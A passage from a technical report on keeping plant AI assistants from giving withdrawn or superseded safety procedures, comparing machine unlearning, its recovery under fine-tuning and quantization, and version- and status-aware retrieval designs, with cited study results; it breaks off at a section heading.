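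The 13 per cent is suspiciously low. These questions offered only a few possible answers, so random guesses in the right format would be correct perhaps a third of the time. A model that scores much lower is either failing to answer properly or avoiding the right answer, and it can avoid the right answer only if it still retains some information about it.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, found signs of such steering inside the network. They estimated how much each neuron (a single number in the model's internal representation) raised or lowered the probability of an answer the model had been trained to forget. If unlearning had erased the fact, the neurons that raised the answer's probability should have lost influence. With standard methods, these neurons changed less than those that lowered it, which became stronger. In the later layers of a model treated with gradient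 difference, the right answer ranked above a wrong one only about 20 per cent of the time, while chance would give 50 per cent.

Direct questions can miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They asked for forgotten facts both directly and through questions that needed a further step of reasoning. For example, if a model has forgotten a man's country of citizenship, an indirect question might ask for the continent. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent reduced accuracy by 72 per cent on direct questions but by only 33 per cent on questions the model could answer by eliminating alternatives.

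Qian and colleagues then applied three treatments that can bring forgotten answers back. In 40 of the 54 comparisons in their results, the models recovered a larger share of the indirect answers than of the direct ones. Lucky guesses may explain part of this difference, since there are far fewer continents than countries. Even so, a site that only asks its assistant for the steps in P-09 is using the easiest test to pass. Technicians are more likely to ask which valve to close before connecting the air hose.

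### Ordinary changes that bring it back

Suppressed knowledge can return even if nobody attacks the model. Plants update their assistants regularly, and an update on an unrelated topic can undo the suppression.

Yang and colleagues made two 3-billion-parameter models forget facts about well-known people, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 general instruction-following examples unrelated to those people. They tested only questions that the models got wrong before this fine-tuning, so accuracy started at zero. It rose to between 14 and 33 per cent for Llama 3.2 and between 18 and 64 per cent for Qwen 2.5 across six standard unlearning methods.

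These figures overstate how much knowledge survived unlearning. Each question had three options, so a model that had lost the facts could still reach about 33 per cent once further training had made its guesses random. The published scores are also the highest each model reached during the fine-tuning. None of the Llama results is clearly above chance, but Qwen's 64 per cent after gradient ascent is hard to explain unless some knowledge survived.

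The evidence is stronger when the later training includes some of the forgotten material. Yang and colleagues retrained the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Four of the six methods then left Llama above 33 per cent, and the highest result was 68 per cent. A site could accidentally do the same by fine-tuning its assistant on a batch of old work permits if one of them quoted two steps of P-09.

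Yang and colleagues propose a method that penalises the growth of neurons that work against the old answer, so training has to weaken the neurons that support it. After retraining on a tenth of the facts, accuracy on the rest was 15 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for Qwen.

Another routine change is to store the weights less precisely, so that the model runs faster or fits on a smaller computer. Unlearning usually makes small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and rounding can erase them. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.412 to 0.409 and the smaller version keeps only one decimal place, both become 0.4. Qian and colleagues found that reduced precision restored 78 to 89 per cent of the forgotten answers after gradient ascent or NPO, across all three models. It restored fewer after some of the other methods on some models. On the largest model, it restored 4 per cent or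 less after two of these methods, but after one of those two it restored up to 87 per cent on the 14-billion-parameter model.

A site therefore has to test the compressed copy that technicians actually use, and repeat the test after every later round of training.

### Forgetting Revision 4 without damaging Revision 5

P-12 Revision 4 is harder to remove than P-09, which is a separate document, because most of Revision 4's text is still in force. If Revision 4 and its replacement share 1,980 of their 2,000 tokens, 99 per cent of the text that gradient ascent makes less likely is text that crews still need.

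Putting Revision 5 in the retain set helps because the two parts of the loss pull in opposite directions on the shared passages and can roughly cancel out, leaving mainly the 20 tokens that differ to change. How well they cancel depends on λ and on how often the model trains on each document. The site could also build the forget set only from questions about the hatch reading, but another procedure might still require that same reading for a different vessel.

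Batorski and Swoboda (2026) warn in *EvoMU* that when the material to forget shares phrasing or facts with the material to keep, a simple loss may suppress too much and leave the model refusing or uncertain about the whole subject. They had a language model write and improve candidate losses. The best losses differed considerably between three standard tests, so a loss that works on published data may not suit a plant's procedures. *BLUR* (2025) reports that popular unlearning methods do badly on retained knowledge when one question mixes forgotten and retained material. For example, a technician might mention that the crew used P-09 last year and then ask what P-12 requires.

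In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how overlap between documents affects unlearning. They wrote five documents about invented professors. Each document described the same 60 professors in different words, plus 12 who appeared in no other document. They trained Llama 3 8B on all five documents and then tried to make it forget one. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

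| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document (lower is better) | Facts in all five documents (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 38.2 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 27.1 | 54.4 |

Retraining did almost exactly what a document controller would want. None of the nine approximate methods came close. Their scores ranged from 24 to 55 on the facts they should have removed and from 34 to 74 on the shared facts. Some of the damage comes from the experiment's design, because Jeung and colleagues continued each method until the model's score on facts found only in the other documents dropped below 70. Stopping earlier would have preserved more of the shared facts but also more of the document being removed. Two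 revisions of a procedure are probably harder to separate than these documents, because revisions share wording as well as facts.

The closest test of an old version against a new one uses software. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) studied functions that the developers of eight Python libraries had deprecated, meaning they advised programmers to use newer functions instead. The study included a case only if the model had produced the old function when completing that code. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, in per cent.

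| Method | Completions with the old function | Completions with the new function | General coding test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 33.5 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 27.4 | 53.1 |

In one model, gradient ascent removed the new function along with the old one. With a retain set, the model used the new function more often than before, probably because the retain set consisted of the model's own alternatives to the old function, which sometimes included the new one. The choice of method mattered less for the other two models, where gradient ascent barely changed how often they used the new function.

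In this study, unlearning also worked on code that the researchers had not used in training, where gradient difference left the old function in 5.1 per cent of completions. That is a much better result than Paul and colleagues obtained with scientific claims. A function has one name, which training can suppress wherever it appears, while a claim can be worded in many ways. "One gas reading at the hatch" is more like a claim, since a model could give the same instruction by telling the crew to sample the air at the opening before going in.

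Liu and colleagues found it considerably harder to remove functions that were deprecated after the model's training data ended. The tank site would have the same problem with a model trained on Revision 4 while it was in force, because nothing in the training text would have marked the hatch reading as outdated.

Nobody seems to have tested unlearning on successive revisions of a safety procedure. The software results suggest that a good retain set can protect a replacement. However, a programmer who gets the old function usually sees a warning, while a tank crew given the old procedure would not.

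### When unlearning is worth using

If the unwanted knowledge came from the site's own fine-tuning, I see little reason to use approximate unlearning. Retraining a small set of added weights removes P-09 more reliably and does less harm to the other procedures.

The case for approximate unlearning is stronger when the knowledge is in the original model. Public guides may have taught it the same compressed-air method, and no plant can repeat pre-training without them. For a supplier whose model serves hundreds of sites, retraining because one site withdrew a procedure would be disproportionate. Approximate unlearning is faster. On models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues' ReVa took an average of six minutes on two graphics processors, compared with three and a half hours for training a model to reply "I don't know". Unlearning could make dangerous answers rarer while the supplier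 prepares a new version, provided the site also has another way of telling technicians about the withdrawal.

Unlearning would be weak evidence in an audit that a withdrawn procedure has been removed. *Separable Expert Architecture* notes that approximate methods give no formal guarantee of removal, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists verifiable unlearning as a direction for future work. The site can show an auditor its test results, but these cover only the questions asked and the version tested.

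If the site retrains the model, it can document the process instead. It can produce the list of training files, the results of a search for P-09 in them and a record linking that list to the model in service. An auditor can check each of these without querying the model, and can compare the training files with the copy of P-09 that the site must keep in its archive. The same survey suggests that future systems could make removal easier to verify by organising data storage and training for that purpose from the start.

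Changing an assistant's weights does not delete any memories or summaries it has stored between conversations, so *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* treats deleting them as a separate task. If the assistant saved a summary of P-09 for a crew in February, the site also has to find and delete that summary.

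## Why similarity search returns superseded documents

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids changing the model's weights, but the model receives only the passages that the search selects. Ordinary search does not check whether a document is in force.

### From a document to five passages

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The software splits each document into passages of up to 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), keeping sentences and paragraphs whole where possible. Neighbouring passages can share up to 32 tokens, so an instruction near a boundary keeps some of its context.

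Splitting also separates the gas test on page nine of P-12 from the revision number and effective date on page one. Unless the software copies those details onto every passage, the gas test enters the index without them.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Opitz and Michail (2026) tested 24 such models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, with vectors of between 384 and 4,096 numbers. Developers usually train embedding models on pairs of texts, so that similar texts get more similar vectors than dissimilar texts do.

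When a technician asks a question, the software makes a vector for it too and compares it with each passage by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. To get q · p, the software multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, ‖q‖ and ‖p‖, gives a score for how closely they point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. For example, with two numbers per vector, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (5, 12) score (15 + 48) / (5 × 13), or 0.97. A passage at (12, −5) would score 0.25.

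The software sorts the passages by score and gives the model the top k. In Ouyang and colleagues' default system, k is 5, so the model doesn't receive passages ranked sixth or lower.

### Two revisions with almost the same score

Suppose a technician asks, "What gas tests does Tank 1 need before entry?" Revisions 4 and 5 both have a passage on this. The passages name the same equipment and use mostly the same sentences, so both match the question well. Small, incidental differences in wording determine which one ranks first.

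*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often search ranks an outdated fact first. Murshed took facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for, stored a sentence for each version, and asked for the current value of 468 of them. Similarity search ranked an outdated sentence first for 53 per cent of the questions, and keyword search did so for 59 per cent. The store held about two versions of each fact, so choosing one at random would have done about as well as similarity search. Whether a sentence was current therefore had little effect on its rank in similarity search.

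For 97 per cent of the questions, the top five results from similarity search included both a current and an outdated sentence, so the model usually received both versions. Sorting the two best matches by date put a current sentence first for 93 per cent of them, but outdated sentences appeared in the top five just as often as before.

These stores held about two sentences per fact, whereas a plant may have copies of Revision 4 in its archive, training slides and dozens of old permits. If five of those copies score even slightly higher than Revision 5, they fill all five places in the search results.

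The words that make a revision important often barely change its vector. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers that differed only in a number. On average, the models ranked the right answer higher 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Opitz and Michail found that two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5 meters" and "7.5 meters" look more alike as text. Changing P-12's sampling depth could therefore leave its vector almost unchanged.

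Negation can have just as little effect. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words have a cosine similarity of 0.96. With one of them negated, the similarity is 0.98.

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared stored facts with later statements that either repeated or contradicted them. The contradictions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original, and the repetitions 0.80. With only 22 contradictions and 32 repetitions, the difference is too small to be meaningful, but the closeness of the averages suggests that a similarity threshold could not safely tell a revision from a duplicate. Yadav's company develops a competing product.

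Better handling of numbers would not solve the problem, because the technician's question contains no number to match, and "one reading" answers it as directly as "readings at three depths". The system can tell which answer is current only from the effective date.

The closest test to plant procedures is in *TimelyRAG* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used legal, university and company rules, and terms of service. A language model wrote successive versions in Korean, changing selected clauses and keeping most of the text. For the legal and university questions, four ordinary search methods put a document with the right version in the top ten only 27 to 32 per cent of the time.

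Confusion between versions explains only part of that result. Even when Nam and colleagues filtered keyword search results by the correct dates, the average ranking score across all four subjects rose only from 0.21 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Much of the difficulty must have another cause, perhaps how similar the artificial documents were to one another. However, real documents also cause confusion between versions. *VersionRAG* (2025), which describes a version-aware system, gives the example of a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js that also brought up pages for versions 14 and 16.

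### A notice that never reaches the top five

P-09 causes a different failure. A technician asks, "How do I clear a blocked transfer line with compressed air?" The old steps match almost word for word. The notice reads, "P-09 is withdrawn from 1 March. There is no replacement. Contact the maintenance supervisor." It has hardly a word in common with the question. The scores might look like this:

| Rank | Passage | Score |
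| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P-09, steps 4 to 7 | 0.84 |
| 2 | P-09, steps 1 to 3 | 0.81 |
| 3 | Training slide on blocked lines | 0.77 |
| 4 | P-09, equipment list | 0.74 |
| 5 | Old permit that quotes P-09 | 0.71 |
| 6 or lower | Notice withdrawing P-09 | 0.38 |

Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, proves that a search of this kind must fail. With k = 5, the proof goes as follows:

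1. The software ranks passages by score alone, highest first.
2. Five passages score higher than the notice, so all five rank ahead of it.
3. The notice therefore ranks sixth at best.
4. The model receives only the passages ranked first to fifth, so it does not receive the notice.

The same reasoning applies for any k. If at least k passages outscore a document, it falls outside the top k. A better language model cannot help, because it never receives the notice.

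The proof doesn't establish how often this happens or how low the missing document ranks. In the invented example, raising k to 6 might be enough to include it. Bacellar tested real security advisories, which announce software flaws, and the release notes that announce the fixes. In a store of 2,318 documents, a small embedding model ranked the right release note 764th on average. A system would have to give the language model hundreds of passages to be reasonably sure of including that note.

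Keyword search can do better if the question and the notice share a rare term. A technician who asks for "the steps in P-09" has typed the one identifier the notice is certain to contain. But most people with a blocked line will describe the blockage rather than cite the procedure number.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

The model often receives both revisions of a procedure when their similarity scores are close, but it receives only the old text when the withdrawal notice is missing. Ouyang and colleagues measured how each situation affected the answers.

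The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used a language model to write questions about facts that had changed, such as the median income in the New Zealand region of Otago. The full collection has 96,124 questions, and they used 10,000 for testing. They gave each model the current date and each document's last-modified date, asked for an up-to-date answer, and told it to reply "Unsure" if it was not sure.

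In the table, the first figure is the percentage of correct answers and the second is the percentage of harmful (wrong or misleading) answers. The remaining answers were uncertain. The first three rows also include two irrelevant passages.

| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 93.0 / 4.3 | 89.4 / 4.9 | 77.2 / 4.1 |
| Current and outdated | 80.8 / 14.6 | 68.5 / 19.4 | 53.7 / 19.9 |
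| Outdated | 14.0 / 81.0 | 12.4 / 77.3 | 8.3 / 69.0 |
| None | 9.4 / 28.6 | 4.1 / 15.1 | 0.7 / 2.1 |

Models gave far more harmful answers with only an outdated passage than with no passage. Without any documents, Qwen 2.5 7B gave uncertain answers to 97 per cent of the questions, but with only an outdated passage it gave harmful answers to 69 per cent. Ouyang and colleagues also tested the whole pipeline, including the search. The models again gave fewer harmful answers when the search found neither the current nor the outdated passage than when it found only the outdated one.

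Most errors in the third row occurred because the models answered faithfully from the only relevant passage they had. In the second row, the models sometimes gave the old answer even though they had the current text.

The bottom row probably understates the risk that a failed search would pose at a plant. The facts had changed after the Llama models' training data ended, and many were details that a model would rarely try to guess. A model that finds no tank-entry procedure may well suggest a gas test based on its general training instead of saying "Unsure".

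Ouyang and colleagues tested models from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platforms' policies. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then added one outdated document. GPT-5.5 changed from a right to a wrong answer on 74 of 83 medical questions. When the prompt told models to follow the document, the rate of such changes rose from 30 to 66 per cent for Llama and from 37 to 75 per cent for Qwen. Companies often give their assistants an instruction like this to stop them inventing things.

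An assistant that already knows the new gas test, perhaps from fine-tuning, can therefore still answer incorrectly if the search returns an outdated document. Four open models were misled less often on software questions, with error rates of 17 to 35 per cent even when the prompt told them to follow the document.

Ranking older documents lower helps only partly. Without an age penalty, Ouyang and colleagues' search engine put a current document in its top five for 87 per cent of questions and an outdated one for 88 per cent. With the penalty, the figures fell to 70 per cent for current documents and 50 per cent for outdated ones. A plant's search engine would also miss some current procedures, because a procedure can be ten years old and still in force.

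### Finding the document that controls the answer

Bacellar argues that search in law, medicine and other regulated fields should start from the best match to the question and then find whatever now controls it. He defines this target in three steps.

- **Supersession relation.** d₁ ⇝ d₂ means that document d₂ supersedes d₁. A rule must allow that type of document to supersede the other, d₂ must be later, and the two must share a subject, such as the same procedure number. The relation carries through a chain, so if Revision 4 supersedes Revision 3 and Revision 5 supersedes Revision 4, Revision 5 also supersedes Revision 3.
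- **Authority closure.** For a set of documents A, the closure adds everything that supersedes a member of the set: cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d ⇝ d′ for some d in A}.
- **Active frontier.** For a set S, the frontier keeps only the documents that nothing else in the set supersedes: front(S) = {d in S : there is no d′ in S with d ⇝ d′}.

Suppose an ordinary search returns P-09 and P-12 Revision 5. The closure adds the withdrawal notice because the notice supersedes P-09. The frontier then drops P-09 and keeps Revision 5 and the notice. Bacellar writes this target as front(cl(Aₖ(q))), where Aₖ(q) is the set of the k best matches to question q.

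A retrieved set must meet two conditions:

1. It contains every document in that frontier.
2. For every superseded document it contains, it also contains at least one document that supersedes it.

A search that returns only P-09 and Revision 5 fails both conditions because the notice is missing. A search that returns Revision 5 alone meets the second condition but not the first. If the search returns Revision 5, the notice, and an old isolation procedure without its replacement, the result meets the first condition but not the second.

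Bacellar proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for retrieval to succeed as he defines it. The proof is short because his definition already includes the second condition, and he assumes that the right answer depends on every document in the frontier. The result is most useful as a checklist, since a tester can apply it to any search system's output without knowing how the system works.

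A set can pass with P-09 in it, as long as it also includes the notice. Bacellar recommends removing superseded documents before the model sees them, since the model may use the old text even when the new text is beside it.

He also proves that a system cannot rely on resemblance if it is to find the superseding document every time, however little that document resembles the question. It must look the document up by subject or date, as his two-stage search does. For the blocked transfer line, the search would first find P-09 in the ordinary way, which is easy because the words match. It would then look up "P-09" in an index of related documents, find the notice and move it to the top of the results.

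### Results on advisories, court decisions and drug records

Bacellar tested the method on three collections of real documents. The table gives the share of questions for which the controlling document was in the top five results. "Dense" search is similarity search with a small embedding model.

| Collection | Questions | Keyword | Dense | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security advisories | 159 | 0.138 | 0.270 | 0.975 |
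| Overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 122 | 0.893 | 0.172 | 0.926 |
| Drug records | 500 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.774 |

The security test is the closest to P-09. A language model wrote a question about each flaw without giving the flaw's official identifier. The questions resembled the advisories, so the search found those easily, but the release notes used different words. None of the 159 release notes contained the relevant flaw's identifier.

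Larger embedding models did not help. In one family of models, the score fell from 0.264 for the smallest model to 0.214 for the largest. In another, it levelled off at 0.283.

Keyword search did well on court decisions because a court that overrules a case normally names it, and the questions named it too. Two-stage search did slightly better there, but the difference is within the margin of error. A document controller could likewise make a notice easier for keyword search to find by repeating P-09's title in it and mentioning the transfer line, the blockage and compressed air.

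For the drug records, Bacellar treated a recall notice as superseding the approved label and asked whether a drug for a certain condition was still approved. Two-stage search missed nearly a quarter of the notices because several drugs treat the same condition, and the first stage sometimes found the wrong one. The test shows that the method finds linked documents, but the links also have to be correct, and the one between recall notices and labels is doubtful. A recall of contaminated lots does not cancel a drug's approval, so an assistant that treated every recall as a withdrawal would give wrong answers.

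Bacellar also gave the security results to GPT-4o mini and asked whether each flaw had been fixed. All of them had, but the model wrongly answered no to 39 per cent of the questions with dense search and 16 per cent with two-stage search. Two-stage search had supplied the release note for 97.5 per cent of the questions, so most of the remaining errors arose after the search had succeeded.

Even when dense search missed the release note, nearly half the time the model still correctly said that the flaw had been fixed. It may have guessed, or another document may have mentioned the fix.

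### When the links are missing or wrong

The most important assumption is that somebody has already recorded which document supersedes which. In the security test, each advisory had an identifier that linked it to its release note, so the score of 0.975 equals the share of questions for which the first stage found the right advisory. Bacellar did not test whether software could discover unrecorded links by reading the documents.

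A plant's register should already record these links for controlled documents, but not for slides, emails or old permits. If the first stage returns a training slide on compressed air instead of P-09, the software has no link to follow. Somebody has to connect the slide to P-09 or keep it out of the index.

The proofs also assume three things, any of which can be false at a plant: the document store does not change during a search, the question identifies its subject, and only one supersession relation applies.

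A question about "Tank 3" may concern tank entry or electrical isolation. If the software looks only at subjects and dates, it may pick the newest document about Tank 3, which could belong to the wrong procedure. Bacellar proves an upper limit on how often such a system can succeed in the worst case:

success rate ≤ φ × R, where φ = 1/κ

R is the probability that the first stage finds the right starting document. κ is the number of documents that share the question's subject, divided by the number in the right chain. If tank entry and isolation each have a chain of three documents about Tank 3, κ is 6/3, or 2. Even if the first stage finds the right starting document 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 45 per cent.

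That limit is higher with rules about which documents can supersede others. In an artificial test on employees' share trading, Bacellar added misleading documents about the same person or company. On the hardest questions, which involved chains of three documents from different sources, the success rate was 65 per cent with dates alone and 78 per cent with rules.

Temporary changes do not fit the scheme well. The ventilation requirement for Tank 3 adds to P-12 without replacing it. If the register records the change as superseding P-12, the frontier drops the main procedure, and the crew learns about ventilation but not about gas readings. If the register has no link between them, the search may miss the ventilation requirement. The site needs a separate "amends" link, but Bacellar leaves combining several relations as an open problem.

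Bacellar's definition requires the superseding document to be later than the one it replaces, but he notes that it can have an earlier publication date. Both statements can be true only if "later" refers to the effective date. The software must also ignore a link until that date, or a crew asking on 15 February would get Revision 5 two weeks early.

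## Enforcing document status during retrieval

Similarity search cannot determine whether one document supersedes another, as Bacellar proved, but most plants already record this in their document-control registers. The search software can check the register and remove every passage that does not apply before passing any text to the model.

*Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works this way. Staff at public-service counters and hotlines ask it about Chinese administrative rules, for example whether a company qualifies for a subsidy. The current version has been running since January 2026. Its documents are mostly notices, service catalogues and fee schedules rather than safety procedures, but many of them differ only in date, region or the people they cover.

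### Storing status as fields

When the site approves a document, the software copies the text into the search index and links each passage to the document's entry in the register. This link connects the gas test on page nine of P-12 to its revision number and effective date, which appear only on page one.

Suppose the temporary ventilation rule for Tank 3 starts on 1 March, the same day as Revision 5. The register might hold these fields:

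| Field | P-12 Revision 4 | P-12 Revision 5 | Temporary change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 3 June last year | 10 February | 24 February |
| In force from | 1 July last year | 1 March | 1 March |
| In force until | 28 February | No end date | 30 June |
| Applies to | All tanks | All tanks | Tank 3 |
| Lineage | Replaced by Revision 5 | Replaces Revision 4 | Amends P-12 |

The software works out from the dates whether a rule is in force, so there is no "in force" field. Someone would have to change a stored status on 1 March and again on 1 July, and a missed change would leave the crew with the wrong rule.

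Wang and colleagues record scope by region, time and the people or organisations a rule covers. A plant would instead record the unit and equipment, and sometimes the contract, because some DOE contractors still had to follow the 2003 configuration management standard after DOE replaced it. Wang and colleagues also split documents between articles instead of after a fixed number of words, so that a passage doesn't combine two rules with different effective dates. For P-12, the software would split the text between steps.

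A revised procedure may need more than one effective date. In a survey of legal search, *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, De Martim (2026) notes that the European standard for identifying legislation separates the date a law enters into force from the date it starts to apply. A plant might need both dates if Revision 5 comes into force on 1 March but applies to Tank 7 only when that tank's monitors arrive.

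De Martim also distinguishes the date a rule takes effect from the date the official system recorded it. If a controller enters the 1 March change three days late, an assistant that recommends the hatch reading on 3 March is following the register as it stood that day. An investigator who can see only the effective dates would wrongly blame the search software.

A simpler design would add a note to the text of each old passage, such as "Superseded by Revision 5 on 1 March". Wang and colleagues rejected this for three reasons. The model might still use the old passage, despite the note, if it matched the question well. A site usually learns that a document is superseded only after indexing it, so it would have to rewrite and re-index old passages for each new revision, whereas changing a field takes one edit. A note also describes a partial replacement poorly.

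Some evidence supports the first reason. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested a small language model on 130 changes to software. The model answered 95.4 per cent of questions correctly when given only the current value, but 84.6 per cent when the text also gave the old one, in the form "was A; is now B".

### P-12 for Tank 3 on three dates

The search could then combine filters like those of Wang and colleagues with Bacellar's method of following links from an old document to its replacement.

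```
find_text(question, tank, date):

    allowed = passages from documents in force on date that cover tank

    lead    = controlled document, of any status, that best matches question
    main    = document in lead's lineage that is in force on date
    changes = documents in force on date that amend main and cover tank

    if there is no main:
        reply "No procedure in force found" and stop
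    if main is a withdrawal notice:
        reply with the notice and stop

    text = allowed passages of main that best match question
           + all passages of changes

    if text does not cover the question:
        reply with what is missing and stop

    give text to the language model
```

The lead can be a superseded or withdrawn document, but the software uses it only to find the right procedure and never passes its text to the model. If the software hid P-09, it could not find the withdrawal notice, which shares almost no words with a question about a blocked line.

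For the question "What does P-12 require before entry to Tank 3?", the results are:

| | 15 February | 15 March | 15 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excluded | Revision 5 and temporary change (not yet in force) | Revision 4 (replaced) | Revision 4 (replaced) and temporary change (expired) |
| Main document | Revision 4 | Revision 5 | Revision 5 |
| Changes added | None | Ventilation | None |
| Text supports | One gas reading at the hatch | Readings at three depths, continuous monitoring and ventilation | Readings at three depths and continuous monitoring |

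The answer changes on 1 July although nobody has edited a document or rebuilt the index.

The software should search by the date of the job. A planner who asks on 20 February about a job on 5 March needs Revision 5, which the site has already approved. If the software searched by the date of the question, the planner would copy the hatch reading into the work package. The software should ask for the job date when someone is planning ahead, and for the tank if the question does not name one.

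The search for the lead can still find the wrong procedure. A question about "making Tank 3 safe" might match the electrical isolation procedure, and every later step would then return current text from the wrong document. Showing the procedure's title above the answer gives the technician a chance to notice the mistake.

The last check, whether the text covers the question, is the hardest to automate. Wang and colleagues' software generates an answer only if the remaining passages meet the question's requirements for version and scope. It doesn't leave this decision to the model that writes the answer, because models can't reliably judge what they can answer. The check confirms that the passages apply, but a current passage about storing the sampling hose would also pass, even though it doesn't mention gas. For hazardous tasks, a site could list the steps that any answer must include, such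 as the gas test, and have the software check for them.

### Filters compared with ranking weights

A search engine could lower the scores of superseded passages, say by 0.10, instead of excluding them. If a technician asks which gas tests Tank 1 needs, Revision 4 might score 0.86 and Revision 5 0.81. The penalty lowers Revision 4 to 0.76, so Revision 5 ranks first. Another technician, who learned the job under Revision 4, asks whether "one reading at the hatch" is enough. Revision 4 now scores 0.93 and Revision 5 0.78, so Revision 4 still ranks first after the penalty, by 0.83 to 0.78.

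Wang and colleagues chose filters because many of their documents are so alike that no fixed penalty would reliably separate them, and because a strong match in wording can outweigh any penalty short of exclusion.

Another option is to retrieve everything and have a language model sort out the conflicts. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 144 questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8 per cent correctly from the right documents alone and 64.6 per cent with outdated ones added. Re-ranking the documents, having a model filter them, and extracting each document's claims and dates for comparison all scored 62.5 per cent, so none restored the lost accuracy. The questions were about general news and facts, but a model choosing between Revisions 4 and 5 of a procedure faces a similar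 task.

A mistake in the fields can cause a filter to hide the right document completely. To limit this risk, Wang and colleagues exclude a document only when their software assigns high confidence to its reading of the fields. Otherwise, the fields affect only the ranking. If too little evidence remains, the software relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order. If that fails, it does not give an unsupported answer.

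A plant should be more cautious about relaxing filters. Widening the search from Tank 3 to all tanks may turn up a general rule that applies, but relaxing the date filter would bring back Revision 4 just when the software had failed to find Revision 5. Wang and colleagues also have to extract fields from documents that other bodies issued, using a model and human review. A plant can read those fields from its own register, so it has less reason to admit a document whose status is uncertain.

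### Results from the deployed system

Wang and colleagues compared their system with Google's Gemini File Search, a hosted service that indexes and searches a customer's files. They gave both systems the same 200 questions and collection of about 73,000 documents, and added no version or scope rules to the Google service. GPT-5.5 gave most of the answers a score out of 100 based on a list of expected points.

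| Result | Wang and colleagues' system | Hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 97.7 | 88.1 |
| Full marks | 189 | 166 |
| Partial marks | 11 | 19 |
| No marks | 0 | 15 |

The gap of 9.6 points is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 13.8). But the developers ran the comparison themselves. The systems also differ in their language models, indexes, file processing and answer templates, so the scores don't show how much of the gap came from filtering.

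The hosted service lost some points for reasons that had nothing to do with old documents. It returned six empty answers and two without citations, all of which automatically scored zero. Full marks on those eight questions would have raised its average by 4 points. It also gave seven wrong answers that did have citations, citing 13 documents each on average. Wang and colleagues describe three of them and do not trace any to a superseded document. In one, the service gave county figures when asked about a whole prefecture.

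The comparison also does not test the P-09 problem. Each of the 200 questions had a source document that answered at least part of it. The researchers' full set of 460 questions includes 40 that they do not class as answerable, but they used none of those in this test. The closest evidence comes from 13 questions that the documents answered only in part, where the right response had to identify what was missing. Wang and colleagues' system averaged 92.3 on these and the hosted service averaged 73.1.

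### Questions about versions and changes

The design so far finds the text that applies on a given date. Staff may also ask which revisions exist or what changed between them. *VersionRAG* handles these questions with a graph, or network of linked records, that has five levels: categories, documents, versions of each document, passages from each version, and changes between versions.

To build the graph, a language model reads the title and version number from each file's first pages, and the software groups versions of the same document and puts them in order. It takes changes from published change lists where they exist. Otherwise it compares consecutive versions line by line, and a language model describes the differences. Another model call classifies each question as being about content, versions or changes. The system answers content questions using a similarity search, restricted to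 one version if necessary, and answers the others from the graph.

The researchers wrote 100 questions about 34 files of software documentation. With DeepSeek-R1 70B as the language model, *VersionRAG* answered 90 per cent correctly, compared with 58 per cent for plain retrieval and 64 per cent for GraphRAG, which builds a general network of concepts. On 20 questions that named a version, *VersionRAG* scored 100 per cent and plain retrieval scored 55 per cent.

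The weakest results were for changes that no change list had announced, such as the removal of a function. *VersionRAG* answered 6 of 10 such questions correctly, while the other two systems answered at most one. At a plant, an unannounced change might be a new alarm setting that is missing from the summary at the front of a revision. A tool that misses four in ten of these changes can't replace a line-by-line comparison by the person who approves the revision.

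*VersionRAG* also depends heavily on its language model. With Llama 3 8B, its overall score fell to 55 per cent, only 8 points above plain retrieval. When the small model built the graph and the large one searched it, the score reached only 74 per cent, because errors made during indexing affect every later answer. A plant can avoid some of these errors by taking version numbers and links from its register.

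*VersionRAG* cannot match calendar dates to versions, so it can't answer questions such as which features arrived in the third quarter of 2023. It would therefore need effective dates before a plant could use it for P-12.

### Ranking by age

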